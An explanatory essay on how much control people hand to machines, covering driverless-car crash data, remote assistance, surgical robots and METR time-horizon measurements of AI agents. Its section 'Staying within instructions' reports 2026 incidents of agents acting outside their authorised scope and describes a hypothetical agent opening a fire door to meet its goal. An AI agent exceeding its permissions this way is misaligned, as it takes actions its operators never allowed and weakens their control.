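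A design domain removes much of the complexity before a trip begins. If ten things could go wrong on the delivery robot's route and its owner ruled out three of them, say snow, flooding and unlit roads, the 1,024 possible combinations would fall to 128. But a taxi company can only choose which streets and weather its cars drive in, not what happens on those streets, so a car can still unexpectedly encounter a burst water main or a police officer directing traffic by hand.

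Limiting the car to a set domain also lets people exercise control in advance, by deciding where it may go. Nobody has to take the wheel as traffic thickens, which people do badly. But the car must be able to stop safely on its own when it reaches the limits of what it can handle.

### The crash record in city traffic

A company could make its cars look safe by choosing easy streets, so a fair comparison needs human drivers in the same places. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, makes such a comparison for the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel by the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and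 miles driven, matched to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location.

Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction among the 11 crash types examined. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or only one vehicle were also significantly rarer, and no crash type was significantly more common.

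The result for intersections is relevant to the claim about control because an intersection has more elements than an open stretch of road, and more relations among them, since each driver's right to go depends on what the others do. If a machine needed a human driver wherever the surroundings became more complex, it would probably do badly at intersections. However, people also find intersections hard, and Kusano and colleagues did not compare busy ones with quiet ones. Their figures show that a car can manage this much complexity without a driver, but not that its advantage over human drivers grows with complexity.

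*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers similar evidence without needing mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections, and a driverless fleet has 32 over the same distance, three of them at intersections. The share at intersections is then 30 per cent for the human drivers and 9 per cent for the fleet. A lower share shows which crashes a machine avoids best, even if nobody knows how far it drove, but not whether it crashes less overall.

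The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison in four cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The results differed between cities, as ConsumerAffairs reported:

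| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

Driverless cars crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix but 35 per cent less often in San Francisco, which is denser and hillier. This gap is the closest these figures come to showing whether the difference between person and machine changes with the surroundings, and it could support the view that machines cope worse with complexity. But the cities also differ in weather, speeds and how well the locals drive. Even in San Francisco the cars crashed less often than people, so the gap is not a reason to return control to human drivers.

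The safety of a driverless car can depend more on its driving system than on the city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers there. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise had a much higher one. These rates are rough because each company had driven only about a million miles or less. Still, the complexity of San Francisco's streets was not enough on its own to determine whether a driverless car should be allowed on them.

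These comparisons have several weaknesses. The IIHS estimates that drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies had to report even trivial ones. The IIHS researchers therefore had to judge how many of 736 reported incidents a human driver would have told the police about, and they settled on 22 per cent. The average human driver is also easy to beat in some respects, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers and those in old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be a harder test. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the comparison mainly demonstrates how well such braking works.

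The peer-reviewed study covers 56.7 million miles, too few to show much about deaths. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on their roads, or roughly one death per 75 million miles. At that rate, ordinary driving would produce less than one death over the distance studied. Waymo has since published its own figures for 271 million miles, up to June 2026. They show about three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 its benchmark predicts. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company, and Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Infobae that such totals can make unusual cases seem less important.

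Waymo's crash record also complicates comparisons between a machine and a person. The cars get help from people, so the record reflects the combined performance of the two.

### What remote staff do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff help driverless vehicles remotely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the arrangement for Aurora's driverless lorries. When a lorry comes to an unusual road closure, its software can request information or advice from a specialist. The software follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry continues to operate without help, for example by pulling off the motorway.

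Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar arrangement. Its agents answer questions from the cars but don't monitor the driving. A car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently go on, and keeps driving while it waits. An agent might tell it whether a passenger has got out or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo says that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies, and that it can reject the reply.

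Other companies give their staff different powers. At May Mobility, an agent can suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes that falls outside its pre-approved behaviour, but the software must still check the choice. Tesla's operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. That is close to the warehouse dispatcher's forty robots. Unlike her, the agents don't have to check each vehicle in turn, because the cars call them. However, this requires a car to detect when it needs help.

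How often remote agents help driverless cars is unknown. All seven companies refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen. The size of its staff doesn't show how often agents help. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could answer 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so the staff could in principle be answering a request every three miles, or hardly any.

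Whether such advice amounts to human control depends on the decision. An agent who suggests a path to a stationary car can often change the outcome in time, unless the car rejects the suggestion. But she can't prevent a collision, because a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 67 metres in five seconds. Waymo says the requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Sending a signal between a Waymo car and an agent also adds a small delay, 150 milliseconds one way for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas.

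The arrangement also reverses the usual order of authority. A person proposes an action and the computer approves it, the opposite of level 5 on the automation scale. The company's managers still control larger matters, since they choose where the cars may drive and can withdraw them. But they have delegated the driving itself almost completely, and traffic is one of the most complex environments in which anyone uses robots.

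### Two failures

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a driverless car can do harm by following its programming. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over towards the side of the road, which its software prescribed after some collisions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

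Pulling over is usually safe, and the engineers had not foreseen a case in which it would injure someone. The crash therefore supports the argument that machines fail in situations their designers did not plan for. It offers less support for putting a remote person in control, since that person would have had only seconds to work out that a pedestrian was under the car. The remedy was to change the automatic response, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that develop too fast for people to handle.

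In another case the person was at fault. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Passing a school bus when its stop sign is out is illegal because children may be crossing. All seven companies had told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. The ability to reject advice protects passengers only if the car can detect that the advice is wrong, and a car that could always do so would seldom need remote help.

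### From rigid bone to soft tissue

Surgeons handed some of their work to robots much earlier than drivers did, but kept far more of it. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues contrasted surgery on bone with surgery on soft tissue. ROBODOC, one of the first surgical robots in clinical use, prepares bone for an artificial joint. The surgeon uses scans of the patient to choose an implant and decide where it should go. The robot then mills a cavity to fit it by itself, while the surgeon watches and can stop it.

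This works because bone is rigid. Once the robot has aligned the scan with the patient's skeleton, each point on the image continues to match the same point in the body while the robot cuts. Soft tissue deforms when an instrument touches it and moves as the patient breathes, so a plan made from a scan taken before surgery may be wrong after the first cut.

Surgeons operating on soft tissue mostly used robots as tools. The da Vinci system reproduces a surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale and filters out tremor. Researchers have also worked on robots that follow the beating of the heart, so the surgeon sees a still image and can operate as though the heart were at rest. Others have built controllers that push back when an instrument is about to enter a forbidden area, such as the tissue behind a membrane in the eye. In each case, the machine takes over what it can calculate, and the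 surgeon decides where to cut.

Like ROBODOC, the RIO system helps to mill bone for implants, but with RIO the surgeon moves the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when it strays outside the plan. The two systems divide the work differently even though they work on the same sort of bone with the same sort of plan. Rigid bone therefore makes it possible, but not necessary, to delegate the milling fully.

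Abbink and colleagues write that the high risk of surgery often rules out full automation, that the complexity of a procedure and how its surroundings change affect how much automation is acceptable, and that conditions can change quickly in ways designers didn't foresee. Any of these reasons would explain why robots mill bone while surgeons operate on hearts, because a beating heart is riskier to operate on, more complex and less predictable than a bone held in place.

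### Eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen, Hansen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) reported that a robot had carried out steps of a gallbladder removal in the laboratory, on organs taken from pigs. The robot had to put clips on the vessels that join the gallbladder to the body and cut between the clips. These soft structures vary from one animal to the next, so the engineers couldn't program a fixed path as they could for bone.

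The surgical robot learned by imitation learning, in which a program learns from recordings of people doing a task. One part of the system processes the camera images and issues short instructions in ordinary language, such as to grasp a vessel. Another part turns each instruction into movements. If an instrument ends up in the wrong place, the first part can issue a correction and the robot tries again. The system completed the steps on all eight organs in the test without human intervention.

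A robot that succeeds on eight organs out of eight could still have a high failure rate. If it failed on 30 per cent of organs, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding on all eight. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 300 successes in a row.

The experiment also left out much of what makes surgery dangerous. A removed organ doesn't bleed when the robot nicks an artery or move with a patient's breathing. The robot did not have to work around scar tissue from an earlier operation or decide to stop because the operation had become unsafe. Abbink and colleagues had urged researchers who evaluate surgical robots to put the effect on patients ahead of measures such as precision, but experiments on removed organs cannot measure that effect.

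Work since then has focused on narrower tasks. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) is part of a line of research on surgical thread, which is hard for a robot to track because it bends and slips. An earlier project in that line was about picking up a needle by handling the attached thread.

In some newer work, the robot assists the surgeon rather than replacing her. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose learning methods on suture following, the assistant's job of managing the thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that such help is feasible. The surgeon still makes every decision about the wound, and the robot has to adapt to her movements. This is closer to cooperation than to delegation, though the learning method is much the same as in the gallbladder experiment.

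### Complexity, predictability or stakes

Machines now do some driving and surgical tasks that only people could do before. The table compares five tasks by three properties that might explain whether people or machines do them. The ratings are rough judgements because nobody has measured all three properties on a common scale.

| Task | Complexity | Predictability | Stakes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
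| Milling bone for an implant | Low | High | High | Robot or surgeon, depending on the system |
| Driving in a chosen part of a city | High | Fairly high | High | Car |
| Getting past an odd obstruction from a standstill | Varies | Low | Lower | Car, with advice from a person |
| Clipping and cutting a removed organ | Moderate | Fairly high | Low | Robot, in an experiment |
| Clipping and cutting in a living patient | Higher | Lower | High | Surgeon |

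Complexity poorly explains which tasks people delegate. City driving is the most complex task here apart from surgery on a patient, and people have delegated it, yet many surgeons still guide the tool when milling bone, a much simpler task. Stakes alone don't explain the difference either, because both a car at an intersection and a badly placed cut can kill someone.

Predictability explains these cases better than complexity does, as long as it means what a particular machine can predict. Individual events on a street are often surprising, but over millions of miles most are of familiar kinds, and a system that has learned from those miles can anticipate them. Cruise's cars did worse than Waymo's in the same city, so predictability must depend on the machine as well as the street. This also explains why machines can now do more without human control, because they got better at dealing with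 streets and gallbladders that are as complex as before.

People seem to demand more proof before they delegate when the stakes are higher. Waymo could gather its proof gradually, with a person in the driver's seat at first, and its cars can usually stop when they are unsure. A surgical robot that stops halfway through cutting an artery leaves the patient in danger, so the same doubt about its abilities is a stronger reason to keep a surgeon in charge.

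People have kept control of only some of the rare and unforeseen cases. Surgeons still handle them, along with nearly everything else. With driverless cars, remote agents handle the cases that leave the car time to ask for help. The car has to handle the rest, however strange they are, as the Cruise taxi had to.

Moving from a removed organ to a living patient raises complexity, unpredictability and stakes together, so the fact that surgeons still do these operations can't show which of the three limits the robot's use. Researchers could separate them by pumping artificial blood through removed organs and moving the organs as an animal's breathing would. This would make the task less predictable without risking anyone's life. If the robot kept succeeding over hundreds of such organs, the remaining reason for surgeons to operate would be the stakes. If it began to fail, surgeons would have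 a reason to keep doing the work even when the stakes were low.

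## AI agents and long, complex tasks in 2025 and 2026

Most experiments on mixed teams used agents with one narrow job, such as suggesting new routes for a convoy. The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are large language models with access to software tools. A person gives such an agent a goal in ordinary language, and it plans the steps, runs programs, reads the results and revises its plan.

The older findings about people probably still apply. A dispatcher who stops watching the warehouse loses track of what is happening there, no matter which program is running it, and a better program doesn't help her check more robots per minute.

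Findings about the limits of machines date quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed attempts by two OpenAI models by what went wrong. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failed attempts. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although its failures were on harder tasks. It gave up too early in 16 attempts, while GPT-4 did so in 8. The newer model was less rigid, which weakens the argument that machines can't adapt to what their designers didn't foresee, but it still had trouble finishing tasks.

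It is less clear whether all-human teams would still outperform teams of people and agents. Older agents did badly partly because they seldom shared information unless asked. An agent that writes fluently could volunteer information, but it could also send more messages than a busy teammate has time to read. Researchers would have to repeat the old missions with new agents to find out which effect is larger.

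### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures what agents can do by their time horizon. This is the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

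Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure at METR, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files was a certain kind of program, took people a few seconds. One eight-hour task was to greatly speed up a tool for testing financial trades.

The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. They timed the successful attempts and took the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people took one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean would be two hours and the ordinary average three hours and 20 minutes. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

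Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which p is 0.5), and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. p follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon.

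An agent with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could safely delegate the first third if she could recognise those tasks, but their length wouldn't help her do so.

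Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not easily find the task length at which it would start to fail.

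In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set.

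### From 50 per cent to 95 per cent

The May figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which come from the older set of tasks, are enough to draw a rough curve and estimate the length of task it would complete 95 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, t is 3.1 hours and h is 16, so

(3.1/16)^β = 0.2/0.8 = 1/4

which gives β ≈ 0.845. At 95 per cent,

(t/16)^0.845 = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19

which gives t ≈ 0.49 hours, or about 29 minutes. The table adds a figure for 99 per cent from the same curve.

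| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours (at least) |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95% | About 29 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last two rows are illustrative, not measured. The 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound, and a higher value would shorten the estimate at 95 per cent. If the true 50 per cent horizon were 32 hours and the 80 per cent figure were right, the curve would be flatter and would reach 95 per cent at about 14 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon at about four hours, which would raise the estimate at 95 per cent to about 51 minutes.

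The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) is a reanalysis of data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that doesn't assume difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. In this analysis, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. An agent that falls slightly short of a 95 per cent success rate on half-hour tasks might therefore still fall short on five-minute ones.

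METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99 per cent, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on any that were faulty. If the scoring were broken on one task in 50, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent.

How reliable an agent must be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a job would take a programmer 16 hours, and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If she spends ten minutes checking the agent's result and does the job herself whenever it fails, she will spend eight hours and ten minutes on average, so a 50 per cent success rate is very useful to her. The same rate would be useless if a failed attempt deleted the customer's data, or if checking took as long as doing the work.

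### Length is not complexity

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make these changes than the staff who maintained the code. The software had the same number of parts and the same relations among them for both groups, so how long a task takes depends on who does it as well as on how complex it is.

A short task can also be very complex. When a warehouse lift breaks down, the dispatcher may have two minutes to redirect forty robots that all affect one another. By contrast, a programmer may spend eight hours speeding up one program while nothing around her changes.

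METR defines tasks in a way that ties length to one kind of complexity. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like repairing a system in which each repair exposes another fault. Longer tasks therefore probably have more steps that depend on one another, which Wood called coordinative complexity.

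METR's test environments, however, are simpler than most real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves other autonomous agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few punish a single mistake. A computer can score all of them.

Kwa and colleagues came closest to separating length from complexity by scoring their longer tasks for "messiness". They used 16 factors meant to capture the differences between tests and hard real-world work, including whether the task is novel, resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Agents also had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information on their own.

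This result supports the claim that task length is not the only condition that limits what people can delegate. It doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the score combines factors that the Norwegian researchers and others treat separately, including changes in the environment (dynamics) and novelty (predictability). An agent that fails on a messy task may have handled the number of parts well but responded badly to something unexpected.

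The analysis also doesn't show that a person should take over messy tasks, because that depends on the difference between people's and agents' error rates. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers left out the failures when they calculated how long a task takes. To test the claim about complexity, they would need to compare how often people and agents fail at pairs of tasks that take people equally long but differ in the number of related parts.

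METR has since directly compared people and agents on one task, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Volunteers had spent two years finding ways to train a small language model faster. METR estimated that each further 1% gain cost about $2,500 in human work, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to find more gains. The best agents were better value than people up to a budget of about $3,300, after which people were better value. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

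In this test, agents had the advantage at first, but people gained it as improvements became harder to find, as one would expect if the Norwegian claim were correct. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and it varied the budget, not the complexity of the task. Much of the difficulty was in coming up with an idea that nobody had tried, since the volunteers had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

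### Where people still step in

The most detailed evidence from everyday work comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how capable its agents appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its researchers use programming agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI wrote that agents need significant human steering to succeed, "especially as task complexity rises".

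This is close to the Norwegian claim, but OpenAI used the estimated human time as its measure of difficulty, so the finding is about task length. An AI program judged which tasks had succeeded. A researcher may intervene because the task is failing, because she wants to save a few minutes, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without her.

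OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks without help. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. The rates were 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent for starting it, and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. It also reports that work which seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so a person may have to examine a result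 closely even if she never interrupted the agent.

People also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming agent. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

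*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which agents were given unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, in which none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

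In all these cases, experts in the work assessed it, and the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had their own views on how to answer their questions. These experts may have been harder on an agent than an outsider would be, but they are also the people who would have to decide whether to use the results. The agents mostly fell short in judging what was worth doing, and a shorter task might need just as much of that judgement.

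Naam argues from the companies' own data that METR's figures greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

Some of this gap may arise because METR timed professionals who were new to the tasks, while the researchers at OpenAI and Google know their own systems. If those researchers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as METR's own staff were, a task that takes a newcomer 3 hours 6 minutes would take them 10 to 37 minutes, which is close to Naam's figures. Familiarity can't explain the whole gap, because the METR-style horizons that Naam estimates for the newest models from an index of general capability are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for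 Google.

### Staying within instructions

In 2026, agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents disclosed by OpenAI and other AI companies. Because an agent can complete a task and still do something nobody allowed, delegating complex tasks requires one that can do them and also stays within its instructions.

Suppose a warehouse agent has to get a late parcel onto a lorry. A weak agent might fail to find a route. A more capable one might open a fire door, or change another warehouse's timetable to free a lorry, and deliver the parcel on time. The second agent would score higher on the usual measure, even if these actions were forbidden. Greater ability can make this problem worse, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed when it tries something forbidden.

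The comparison of error rates needs one more term to cover this. If the agent goes outside its instructions with probability s and each breach costs B, its expected loss on each decision is

p₁ · L + s · B

In the second complex case earlier, the machine's expected loss was 10 and the dispatcher's was 16, so the machine should decide. If the machine also exceeded its instructions once in 1,000 decisions, with a loss of 10,000 each time, its expected loss would rise to 20 and the dispatcher should decide. A test that counted only late parcels would miss this added loss.

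METR reviews attempts for cheating before it counts them as successes, but its time horizons measure how often agents complete tasks, not what they would do with access to a company's other systems. A high time horizon is therefore no evidence that s is low.

Limiting an agent's access reduces this risk without requiring the dispatcher to approve every decision. An agent with no access to the fire doors can't open them, however complex the situation. Such limits work like the design domain of a driverless taxi, but they depend on someone foreseeing what the agent might try to use, which gets harder as more systems are connected.

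### How long the limit might last

On one reading of this evidence, complexity limits delegation only for a short time, because the complexity agents can handle is rising so fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the 50 per cent horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR found similar growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed widely. Kwa and colleagues found that agents were improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If people have to take over only because agents aren't yet good enough, any complexity threshold for doing so will soon be out of date.

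Continued growth in time horizons may also make agents more reliable on long tasks. On the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 per cent horizon is about 33 times as long as the 95 per cent horizon, a gap of about five doublings. If the curve kept its shape as horizons grew, agents would complete 16-hour tasks 95 per cent of the time after 20 months if horizons doubled every four months, or after about three years if they doubled every seven. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because those at 50 and 80 per cent have done so.

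The other reading is that the limit persists wherever a job requires high reliability. Agents that succeed on half of all two-day jobs may still fail too often on half-hour ones to handle a hospital's records unsupervised. People also give agents longer and harder work as they improve, so people may intervene about as often as before.

High reliability is also hard to prove. Like the surgical robot, an agent would need about 300 successes in a row to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. With 300 different eight-hour tasks, one successful human attempt at each would take 2,400 hours, nearly as many as the 2,529 hours of human attempts that Kwa and colleagues collected for their entire study. An agent might therefore become reliable enough for such work well before anyone could prove it.

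The first reading is better supported for software that a computer can test, and the second for work that depends on judgement or where one failure does lasting harm. Newsroom America reports that the central question is how far progress on tasks with automatic checks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Developers train agents by rewarding success, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. It may take years, for example, to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

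A company can get around part of the limit by dividing long jobs into short ones. If it split a 16-hour job into 32 half-hour pieces and a person spent five minutes checking each, the checks would take two hours and 40 minutes, and the person could catch a mistake before the agent built on it. This works well when the parts of a job are nearly independent and worst when each part depends on many others, because a piece can then pass its own check and still not fit the rest.
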